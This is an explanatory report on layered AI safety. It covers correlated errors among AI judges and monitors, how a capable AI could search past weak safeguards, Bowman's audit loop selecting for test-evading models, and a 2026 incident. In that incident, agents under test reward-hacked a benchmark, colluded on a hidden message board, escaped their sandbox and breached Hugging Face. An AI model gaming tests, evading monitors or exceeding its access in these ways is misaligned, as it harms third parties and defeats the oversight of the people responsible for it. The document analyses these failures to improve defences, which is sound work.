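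Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more often in their errors if they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after allowing for these factors.

Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict simply because some wrong answers appeal to nearly everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions, and for each pair they used the other 36 to estimate how likely models were to choose each wrong answer. On average, pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than this baseline predicted.

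Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Their similarity measure corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree just by being right. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and its cause is still unclear.

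If the trend continues, a model that checks other models will become less independent of them as both improve. This is a problem even if no system is deceptive and none collude. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others without an answer key, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found a similar bias in all nine judges they tested. For example, a judge from the Qwen family of models scored a small Qwen model at 71 per cent and a more capable model from the Llama family at 67 per cent. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

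Similarity between models may also directly weaken weak-to-strong training, one of the seven methods. Goel and colleagues tested this training with 12 pairs of small models on 15 tasks, and the student improved more on tasks where its mistakes differed from its supervisor's. Controlling for the accuracy gap between student and supervisor removed much of this relationship, but not all of it. They could not make the models differ without also changing how capable they were, so they could not show that the difference caused the improvement.

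### How many opinions is a panel worth?

A developer who distrusts one AI judge can ask several. Survey statisticians have a formula for how much that helps. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much statistical information as

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0, nine judges are worth nine. As k grows, n can never exceed 1/ρ, so adding judges soon stops helping, much as adding layers does when they share a cause of failure.

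*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected if they were independent.

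Some sentence pairs are ambiguous, so the majority view on them is not clearly correct. But even on items where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Their errors became more alike when they were asked to reason step by step, and also when only the best judge from each model family was kept. The second result suggests that using models from different companies is not enough to make their errors independent.

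Newer models have since overtaken those in Kohli's panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which had to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

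Part of this correlation may come from faulty reference answers. If a label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly are marked wrong together. With judges this accurate, even if only 2 per cent of the labels were wrong, they could account for about a quarter of the apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10 per cent of the labels at random barely affected the correlation in their main panel of ten open-weight judges (models that anyone can download). But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels would matter much less for them.

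Weaker models made different mistakes from the leading ones. The average correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90 to 91.5 per cent on the 400 pairs. But the three recent models alone scored 93.3 per cent on those pairs. On 300 pairs from a dataset made for safety training, the mixed panel scored 71.3 per cent and the three recent models scored 68 per cent.

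A majority vote can lose the benefit of adding weak judges, because the others may outvote the one that noticed the problem. A safety monitor can instead let any one judge stop an action until a person has looked at it. Harm then gets through only if every judge misses it, but false alarms become more common.

Under that rule, the important figure is how often all the judges fail at once, which average correlations can understate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3 per cent. A standard statistical model based on the average pairwise correlation predicted 0.11 per cent. The gap remained when the researchers kept only one model from each provider.

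People may be a more independent layer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth four to six independent votes. Yet people may lose some of this independence when they work with an AI assistant. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that human errors were more similar to the model's when people had AI assistance. It still describes a large opportunity to combine human and model judgements, but none of the methods it tested could reliably identify when to trust the person over the model.

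Nearly all of these experiments measured mistakes on test questions, which are not safety failures. The errors of two monitors watching for sabotage could be more or less correlated than these mistakes. More direct evidence is starting to appear. For example, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests whether safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, fail on the same prompts.

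### Choosing methods that fail differently

Because Dung and Mai prefer methods that fail differently, they recommend that leading companies test whether debate works as part of ordinary training and, if it does, add representation engineering. They also suggest that publicly funded projects pursue Scientist AI, since such projects can accept a safety tax that a company in a race cannot. They consider dangerous generalisation one of the field's most pressing research problems because it affects six of the seven methods.

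They also recommend keeping some methods in reserve. If AI systems trained in the usual way began to resist shutdown, developers would benefit from having another training method ready that was less likely to produce that resistance.

Safety methods with different names can still fail in the same way. Researchers proposed unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training the model to refuse harmful requests, but Goel and colleagues cite later work that found the two functionally similar. They suggest that funders measure how similar models are after different safety treatments, to check whether they are funding distinct approaches.

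Tieman and Markou offer one way to choose models that differ. They measured how much two models' answers to open-ended questions have in common by compressing the answers together with a data-compression program. Shared failure on separate test questions was about half as high among the most different pairs as among the most similar. The relationship was fairly weak, and nobody yet knows whether it holds for safety failures.

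A developer can also test a new method on the cases that its existing layers miss. In a hypothetical example, the existing layers miss 100 of 10,000 harmful actions. One new monitor misses 2 per cent of the 10,000, including 60 of those 100. Another misses 20 per cent of the 10,000, but only 25 of those 100. A developer who compared only the overall rates would choose the first monitor and let through 60 harmful actions instead of 25.

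## Can layers hold against an AI that looks for the gaps?

A developer who measures how often a monitor misses harmful actions has to assume the actions will stay much the same. But an intelligent opponent can study the defences and choose the actions they miss.

The main objection to layered safety has three premises. Accidents happen at random, but an intelligent opponent searches for weaknesses. Above some level of ability, such an opponent can get past every weak layer with little extra effort. A misaligned superintelligence would be above that level. If all three are true, ten weak layers would protect against it little better than one would.

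### Search instead of chance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), showed how much search matters in MIRI's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. He described a hypothetical program that takes one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If the inputs it receives are unrelated to the flaw, the program will not misbehave before the end of the universe, even at a billion inputs a second. An attacker who understands the program may be able to find a bad input directly.

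Random testing therefore reveals little about how well a system will withstand an attacker. Yudkowsky's imaginary program would pass a million random tests like the ones Knight and Leveson ran, or even a trillion, without revealing its flaw.

An AI can look for gaps in its safeguards without being hostile. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives the example of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that AIXI's creators would control the signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal itself. AIXI would be working as designed, because reward is its only goal.

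The same article explains why computer security is harder than building bridges, which weakens Millidge's comparison of AI safety with bridge-building. An engineer needs to find one design that stays up, while a security designer needs one that withstands every attack the opponent can carry out. A design that has withstood every attack so far may still fail against the next one.

### One skill against many layers

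Yudkowsky also gives examples of a strong opponent getting past extra layers with little extra effort. In one, a programmer encrypts a file of passwords and hides the key elsewhere on the computer. The programmer could encrypt that key too, hide the second key, and carry on until there were seven keys in seven places. But someone who has found the first two has probably discovered a way to read the whole disk, and can find the other five the same way. In another, an amateur applies twenty home-made codes one after another, thinking they can't all be breakable. Yudkowsky says an intern at the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, would crack the whole thing in an afternoon.

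In the beta-factor model, an AI that looks for gaps raises β, the share of failures with a common cause. If one skill defeats every layer, β is 1 and extra layers add no protection.

An extra part can even help the opponent. Arbital cites Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, which originally scrambled each letter with three wheels. In 1926 its designers added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels. The reflector made the cipher more complicated, but it also meant that the machine never encoded a letter as itself, which codebreakers found extremely useful.

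These examples are most convincing for layers of the same kind. The seven keys are all files on one disk, so an attacker who can read the disk gets all seven. A sandbox and a human reviewer have less in common, because escaping a sandbox takes skill with software and fooling a reviewer takes skill with people. A human attacker may have only one of those skills, but a superintelligence would by definition have both. The second premise is therefore much more plausible for a superintelligence than for a system about as capable as a human expert.

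### Ordinary paranoia and security mindset

Yudkowsky calls the seven-key approach "ordinary paranoia". The programmer imagines ways somebody might attack and blocks each one. Security mindset, a term he takes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, involves asking what assumptions the system's safety depends on and designing it to need as few as possible.

For passwords, the better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each one, a scrambled form that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file still does not have the passwords, so safety no longer depends on keeping attackers from reading the disk.

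Yudkowsky objects to a series of weak defences with no strong one among them, but he would add layers to a strong defence. If passwords were stored as hashes, he would still stop people from reading the password file, in case somebody has secretly broken the hash. He would also mix random data into each password before hashing it, in case some users choose weak ones.

He applies the same reasoning to AI. When someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to gain power very quickly, he replied that its designers shouldn't have to guess. They could build it to suspend itself whenever it had improved by more than a set amount, and to wait until a programmer approved the change. It would then be safe at any speed of improvement, as long as the mechanism worked. He also prefers a list of permitted methods to a list of forbidden ones, because safety then doesn't depend on an operator noticing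 a danger and pressing a button in time.

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* turns this into a general rule that designers should never run an AI that is searching for ways to hurt them, even if they expect the search to find nothing. If they are worried about what an AI might do on the internet, they should first try to build one that would do no harm there, then keep it offline anyway as a fallback. The article compares the fallback to a reactor's containment building, which engineers build but don't plan to need. If the AI did try to escape, its designers should conclude that one of their main assumptions was false, even if the barrier held.

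Both sides would build the sandbox, but they disagree about whether a safety plan may depend on it.

AI designers do not yet have anything like the one-way hash. Arbital calls putting its principle into practice a major open problem. For example, an AI told to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so a capable search for ways to fetch the coffee will tend to find ways of staying on. Obvious fixes tend to recreate the problem in another form. If designers make the AI want people to be able to switch it off whenever they choose, it may try to influence that choice.

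Applying a security mindset also takes time. In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky writes that developers can't add robustness to software after building it. He estimates that securing a new kind of system lengthens development by at least two years or 50 per cent, whichever is less, and calls even that very optimistic. A safety argument with few assumptions also has little to fall back on if one of them is wrong. Yudkowsky accepts that two true assumptions are better than one false one.

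### Many attempts

An opponent that searches can also try more than once. Suppose that five independent layers each fail 10 per cent of the time, so that together they let through one attempt in 100,000. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

For 100,000 attempts, this is about 63 per cent. A sixth layer of the same strength would lower it to about 10 per cent, but a million attempts would bring it back to 63 per cent.

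This calculation assumes that the opponent learns nothing from its failures. If it can tell which layer stopped it and reuse whatever got it past the earlier ones, it needs only about ten attempts per layer, or about 50 in total instead of 100,000. Developers therefore have good reason not to reveal which layer blocked an action.

Failed attempts also give the defenders information. Suppose one failed attempt in a hundred sets off an alarm, and people then shut the system down for good. The opponent gets about a hundred attempts on average, and its chance of ever succeeding falls from 63 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. In this example, the alarm reduces the risk more than two extra layers would. But a patient opponent might behave well until it had a plan it was almost sure would work, so there would be no earlier failures to set off the alarm.

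### What the AI knows and how hard it can search

Beren Millidge, who made the case for layers in 2023, accepts that a powerful misaligned AI might be able to break all of them at once. But he argues that the AI does not know exactly which defences are in place and, if its developers are careful, cannot find out without setting off an alarm. This makes waiting less useful to the AI, because it cannot be almost sure that a plan will beat layers it doesn't know about.

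In *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, Millidge lists what an AI would have to know to deceive its testers. It would need to know that its goals differ from its creators' and that they would probably shut it down if they found out. It would also need to know what behaviour they expect, how to tell a test from real use, and roughly how their tools for reading its internal activity work. Millidge thinks no AI could work all of this out from nothing, but he admits that ordinary training data already contain much of it, so he proposes removing research on alignment and machine learning from the data.

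One objection is that developers want AI systems to help with safety research, which requires knowing the field. Millidge suggests training a model without this material, checking that it is safe, and only then teaching it the research. Even then, developers would withhold some information, such as their exact test procedures. Millidge accepts that a superintelligence might work out the missing information anyway, but says that nobody knows yet and that the filtering would have little downside.

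A safeguard that developers hide from the AI is also harder for outside experts to check. Arbital quotes Schneier's observation that anyone can invent a code that they can't break themselves. Cryptographers publish their methods so that other experts can spend years attacking them. As a compromise, a company could publish the kinds of test it uses and keep the particular test cases secret.

Millidge also replies that some layers weaken the AI's search itself. Developers can limit its memory and computing power. They can also have it consider only the near future, or choose at random among good plans instead of always taking the one it rates highest. In the example with five layers, cutting the number of attempts from 100,000 to 1,000 lowers the chance of a breach from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. Such a limit makes all the other layers more effective, but it also carries a safety tax, because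 it may keep the AI from searching widely enough to do useful work such as finding a new drug.

### Bowman's loop

In his essay *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman is more specific about how many layers might be enough. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Most of his bumpers detect misalignment so that developers can correct it before it does serious harm. He recommends them partly because he expects a proper theory of alignment to come too late for the first systems near the level of human experts.

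The process is a loop:

1. Developers train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, using existing methods.
2. They audit it several times along the way with many methods at once. For instance, they examine its internal activity and use prompts that take it out of its usual role as an assistant.
3. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, perhaps in the training data or in how they reward the model.
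4. They rewind the training as far as necessary, change whatever seems to have caused the problem, and train again.
5. They repeat this until the audits find nothing more. Then they release the model and keep monitoring it, and a serious warning sign sends them back to the third step.

If the model keeps failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment is proving so difficult.

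As a limited early example, Bowman describes the development of Claude 3.7. In tests, partly trained versions engaged in reward hacking on programming tasks, meaning they earned the reward without doing the work properly. Anthropic adjusted the training and reduced the problem, though Bowman says related shortcuts could still make the released model frustrating to use.

He does not think any one detection method is reliable enough, but he expects "a half-dozen or so", each built to a high standard, to catch any dangerous misalignment in systems at this level. To escape them all, a model would have to pursue a harmful plan without leaving any sign of it in its internal activity or written reasoning, and tell real opportunities from many artificial tests. People would also be spot-checking its work, and it would not be much more intelligent than they are.

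Six imperfect methods might be enough if they fail independently, because their miss rates multiply. If each misses 46 per cent of misaligned models, all six together miss only about 1 per cent. But if 5 per cent of misaligned models have some feature that hides them from every method, the six together miss at least 5 per cent.

Bowman's evidence that detection works is that, as of 2025, there had been essentially no naturally occurring case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because nobody would know that a model had fooled every test until it caused visible harm. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* raises the same difficulty about Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4, namely how auditors can rule out serious problems they failed to find.

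Bowman recommends testing the bumpers by having a team with full knowledge of them build a misaligned model and try to get it past them. If the model gets through, the bumpers need work, but catching it is only indirect evidence of safety, since a model can be misaligned in many other ways. A January 2026 entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that the company's audits can catch models trained to sabotage it overtly, though a model that hid its sabotage would be a harder test.

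### Retrying until a model passes

Bowman warns that repeating the loop selects for models that evade the tests. Each time developers catch a problem and train again, they become slightly more likely to end up with such a model. He thinks developers with excellent versions of all the bumpers could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without making the tests much less reliable, but with only two or three bumpers and some bad luck, a handful of repetitions could let a dangerous model through. He has no measurements to support these figures, and he says it would be hard to be very confident about the higher one.

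Retrying can be dangerous even if the tests never get any worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the audits pass every aligned model and miss 1 per cent of misaligned ones, and that developers keep training new models until one passes. If a is the share of attempts that produce an aligned model, the probability that the passing model is misaligned is

P = 0.01(1 − a) / (a + 0.01(1 − a))

| Share of attempts that produce an aligned model | Average number of attempts until a model passes | Probability that the passing model is misaligned |
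|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 10% | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 91% |

The audits are equally good in every row, but the rows differ in how often training works, which the developers don't know. Even if training never produced an aligned model, a misaligned one would pass the audits after about a hundred attempts on average.

The number of attempts helps developers estimate whether a model that passes is misaligned. Suppose they think the success rate is equally likely to be 50 per cent or 1 per cent. If the first model passes, there is about a 3 per cent chance that it is misaligned. If five models fail and the sixth passes, the chance is about 28 per cent. Bowman predicts that the loop will probably end after fairly few repetitions, and in this example that matters for safety as well as cost. Developers would do well to decide in advance how many failures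 should make them change plans.

The miss rate may also rise, depending on how developers use the test results. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, Matt MacDermott (2025) compares two ways of using an alignment test. In his example, only 10 per cent of training ideas produce an aligned model, and the test is right 90 per cent of the time. If developers try one idea after another and discard each model that fails, the first model to pass has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If they instead train the model to pass the test, and the test is easy to fool, the chance is probably only 10 per cent, because the training would turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment.

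John Wentworth described a similar effect in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In his example, a software executive rewards programmers when fewer error messages appear on a dashboard. The programmers stop their code from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers have as many problems as before.

Bowman's loop is somewhere between MacDermott's two cases. The developers use the audit findings to decide what to try next, but they do not train the model to pass the audits. MacDermott says that in ordinary machine learning this kind of search spoils a test much less than training on it does. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that the distinction is less clear, because ordinary training goals already overlap with many possible measures of alignment. It suggests using some of these measures in training and holding others in reserve.

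Much depends on whether the developers fix the cause of a problem or only hide its symptoms. Suppose that 10 per cent of attempts produce an aligned model and the audits miss 1 per cent of misaligned ones, so that a model that passes has an 8 per cent chance of being misaligned. Fixing the cause might raise the share of successful attempts to 50 per cent, which would lower that chance to 1 per cent. Hiding the symptoms might instead raise the audits' miss rate to 20 per cent, which would raise the chance to 64 per cent. In both cases the developers would see the warning signs disappear. Bowman suggests introducing new bumpers late in the process, because the earlier attempts will not have selected for models that get past them.

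This has become a practical concern. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, has a section about the risks of "contamination or 'Goodharting'". Goodharting means improving a measurement without improving the thing it is supposed to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) comments on the company's next such report, from August 2026, and lists "grading pressure" on models' written reasoning among the problems. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, all the bumpers that rely on reading it may become less dependable at the same time.

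### The capability ceiling

Bowman limits his claim to systems that are not substantially superhuman. Above that level, he expects both assumptions behind the loop to start failing. Existing methods will probably be less able to align a system that reasons much better than people do, so the loop might never end. A system much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might also get round the bumpers in ways no human tester would have thought of, so passing the audits would be weaker evidence that it was aligned.

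The two problems make each other worse. Suppose that, below the ceiling, half of all attempts produce an aligned model and the audits miss 1 per cent of misaligned ones, as in the table. A model that passes then has a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned. If, above the ceiling, only 10 per cent of attempts succeed and the audits miss 30 per cent of misaligned models, that chance rises to 73 per cent.

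Bowman and Yudkowsky are therefore mostly talking about different systems. Bowman means AI that is about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields and that people can still test and check. Yudkowsky and the Arbital articles mainly discuss AI that may be smarter than its designers. Millidge is closer to Bowman because he wants to limit an AI's abilities so that its developers face "a concrete bounded adversary" instead of one that can search without limit. Someone could consistently believe that six good bumpers would catch a misaligned system at the level of a human expert and that no number of them would contain a superintelligence.

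They still disagree about how much to rely on knowing where the ceiling is. Bowman admits it won't be easy to tell when a system has reached it, but he expects capability tests, red-teaming and warning signs from earlier models to provide substantial evidence. Yudkowsky would rather avoid a design whose safety depends on that estimate. A system might also be superhuman in one field and ordinary in others, and some fields matter more for getting past safeguards. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview calls it the best-aligned model the company had released. It also says the model's skill in software engineering and cybersecurity makes it more capable of working around restrictions.

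In a 2026 post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that weaknesses in current audits are not yet critical, because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. It expects developers will have to rely more on audits of future models, which may be more dangerous and better at avoiding detection. The post's author was unsure whether today's methods alone could reliably catch a misaligned leading model about a year after the post.

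## What did AI developers' layers do in the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. The incident is rare evidence of how a leading developer's layers performed against its own models outside a planned experiment.

### OpenAI's policy before the incident

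In December 2025, OpenAI said it would plan as though its new models could pose a "High" risk and would reduce that risk with a "layered safety stack", as Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg.

OpenAI's rules concentrated on the public release of models. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, sets capability thresholds called High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI could not deploy a model at the High threshold until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. The framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical threshold. A model below Critical could therefore run inside the company with fewer layers than a public chatbot has, even if it was more capable. The model that did most of the damage in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

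### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Its staff had been running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. Most of the agents involved in the attack ran on the research prototype, and the rest ran on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

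Many agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks, which is a form of reward hacking. From 8 July, some reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems. They ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of machines. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

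OpenAI also asked Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's chief scientist, summarised their findings. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, and they then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept it. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

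For the outside investigation, two METR employees and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, while the version of the report that Redwood Research published gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May, when the behaviour first appeared, so the evidence about its origins comes mainly from OpenAI.

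Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm about other activity in OpenAI's systems prompted an investigation, and a day later its staff found the connection between its models and the attack.

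### One layer or several?

OpenAI describes several kinds of protection in its technical report. They were in very different states when the agents attacked.

| Protection | State during the July tests | What happened, or what OpenAI found later |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | In place, but training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour | Agents cheated and ignored their limits |
| Sandbox and network limits | In place | Agents got past them |
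| Filters, product instructions and automatic review of actions | Off or absent | Automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs tested |
| Monitoring of models' written reasoning | Mainly covered internal coding work, not research tests | The expanded system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |
| Security alarms | In place | Alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
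| Human response | In place | Staff let the test continue in June and resumed testing in July |

By July, alignment had already failed, since the agents were trying to cheat. Only the sandbox, with its network limits, could still stop an agent without a person stepping in. The incident was therefore closer to one layer failing than to a full set of layers failing.

OpenAI had removed several layers at once by testing the models outside its normal product settings. It turned off the filters so that the test would reveal the models' full abilities, and it gave research models lighter instructions than its products use. There is a good reason to test this way, since a developer that tests a model only with its safeguards on may underestimate what the model could do without them. But OpenAI was asking its models to practise hacking while few of its layers against hacking were working.

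The failures of alignment and the sandbox were also connected. Once the agents were looking for a way to cheat, the sandbox had to withstand a deliberate search for its weak points, and training had made that search more likely. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research prototype and found that the model had probed its surroundings for forbidden tools increasingly often as training went on, and some of those attempts had earned it a reward.

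The missing layers might have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. As a rough illustration, if the number of agents that joined the attack had fallen a hundredfold, there would have been 7 instead of 700. Seven could still have been dangerous, because the agents shared what they discovered and only one had to find a way through, but so few agents would have had much less to share.

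A simpler measure, removing the impossible tasks from ExploitGym, could have worked before any barrier was needed, and would have belonged to the first of the IAEA's five levels of defence. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and its developers had warned that some might be impossible. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. Agents were also more likely to use the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

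### Alarms that did not stop the test

OpenAI had several chances to act before agents broke into Hugging Face. On 8 May, an agent that could not complete its task tried to reach the internet and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded. At about that time, more than six weeks before the break-in, a team inside OpenAI noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July an internal service crashed, and a second alert led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. The responders shut it down, cut off the agents' access and blocked the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were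 on the internet again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

The alarms worked better than the response to them. In a hypothetical case where alarms catch 90 per cent of escapes but staff stop the test after only a third of the alerts, the two together stop 30 per cent of escapes. Perfect alarms would raise that to only 33 per cent, while requiring staff to stop the test after every alert would raise it to 90 per cent. Such a rule would have helped in June, because staff can easily discount an alert about hacking when the test consists of hacking.

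The repairs in early July also addressed particular routes without changing the agents' behaviour. Yudkowsky's criticism of "ordinary paranoia" applies here, since the responders blocked the attacks they had seen and the agents found another. Arbital's non-adversarial principle implies that OpenAI should have questioned its assumptions after the attempt of 8 May, even though the barrier held.

### Rival readings

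CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that OpenAI blames both alignment and security for the incident. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls. It also calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led other agents astray. That description is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's timeline, which includes similar behaviour in May and June. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

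In a September 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that known methods of AI control would have prevented the attack. They use "control" to mean measures outside the AI system, whereas alignment changes the system itself. They say AI developers support defence in depth in principle, but that alignment has received by far the most attention and investment in practice. They expect extra investment in control to do more good than the same investment in alignment.

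OpenAI's experiments make the kind of comparison that the halving rule calls for, and they support Kapoor and Narayanan's view, at least for agents like those of July. Measures the company already used in its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions that its alignment training had failed to prevent in the runs it tested.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not think old security methods will be enough for long. They call for research on controlling more capable agents, for tools that make known techniques easy to use, and for changes inside companies so that people use them. They want control to become part of every job, as cybersecurity has, and they want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. Since neither alignment nor control stops a malicious user, they would also strengthen defences against specific harms, such as cyberattacks and biological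 weapons. They admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, finds the incident much more alarming. According to the introduction to his November 2026 lectures (Christiano and Wiblin), he argues that it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely. Christiano sits on the OpenAI board committee that governs safety and security, though he gave the lectures in a personal capacity.

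Christiano thinks current training methods produce models that want high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If so, better control could stop agents like those of July while later ones became harder to catch. Kapoor and Narayanan see the same evidence more hopefully, because the agents' behaviour was discovered while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, which gives society time to respond.

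These readings are compatible, because known precautions could have stopped the July agents even if the agents' behaviour was an early form of something that those precautions will not stop. The main disagreement is about whether control can improve as fast as the agents do. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that it can, given the right investments and policies, while Christiano thinks developers may need to slow down.

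### What one incident can show

The attack strongly suggests that an ordinary sandbox is not enough for agents that are good at hacking. It is weak evidence against relying on a single robust solution, because nobody had claimed that OpenAI's sandbox was one. Supporters of that approach could cite the attack as a reason to improve alignment, since a model that reliably stayed within its limits would not have looked for a way out.

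The incident also doesn't show that a full stack would have held. OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI expanded the system after studying the incident, so it knew what kind of behaviour to look for. The replay also couldn't test whether the agents would have changed their plans when somebody responded.

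OpenAI says the July agents were highly explicit in their written reasoning about trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and it found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. A monitor that reads such reasoning might do much worse against a model that did not write down its plans.

A single event also isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and only incidents that somebody noticed become public. Anthropic has disclosed a similar case, in which its Claude models escaped testing and breached three companies, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Similar failures at two developers make bad luck a less likely explanation, but two cases are still too few to estimate how often several working layers would fail together.

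### The rebuilt stack

In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company said it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at all stages of training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, has a fuller version with four layers:

- Model alignment makes a system less likely to attempt something harmful.
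- Sandboxing restricts what it can reach.
- Blocking safeguards stop dangerous requests or actions.
- Monitoring detects bad behaviour so that people can step in.

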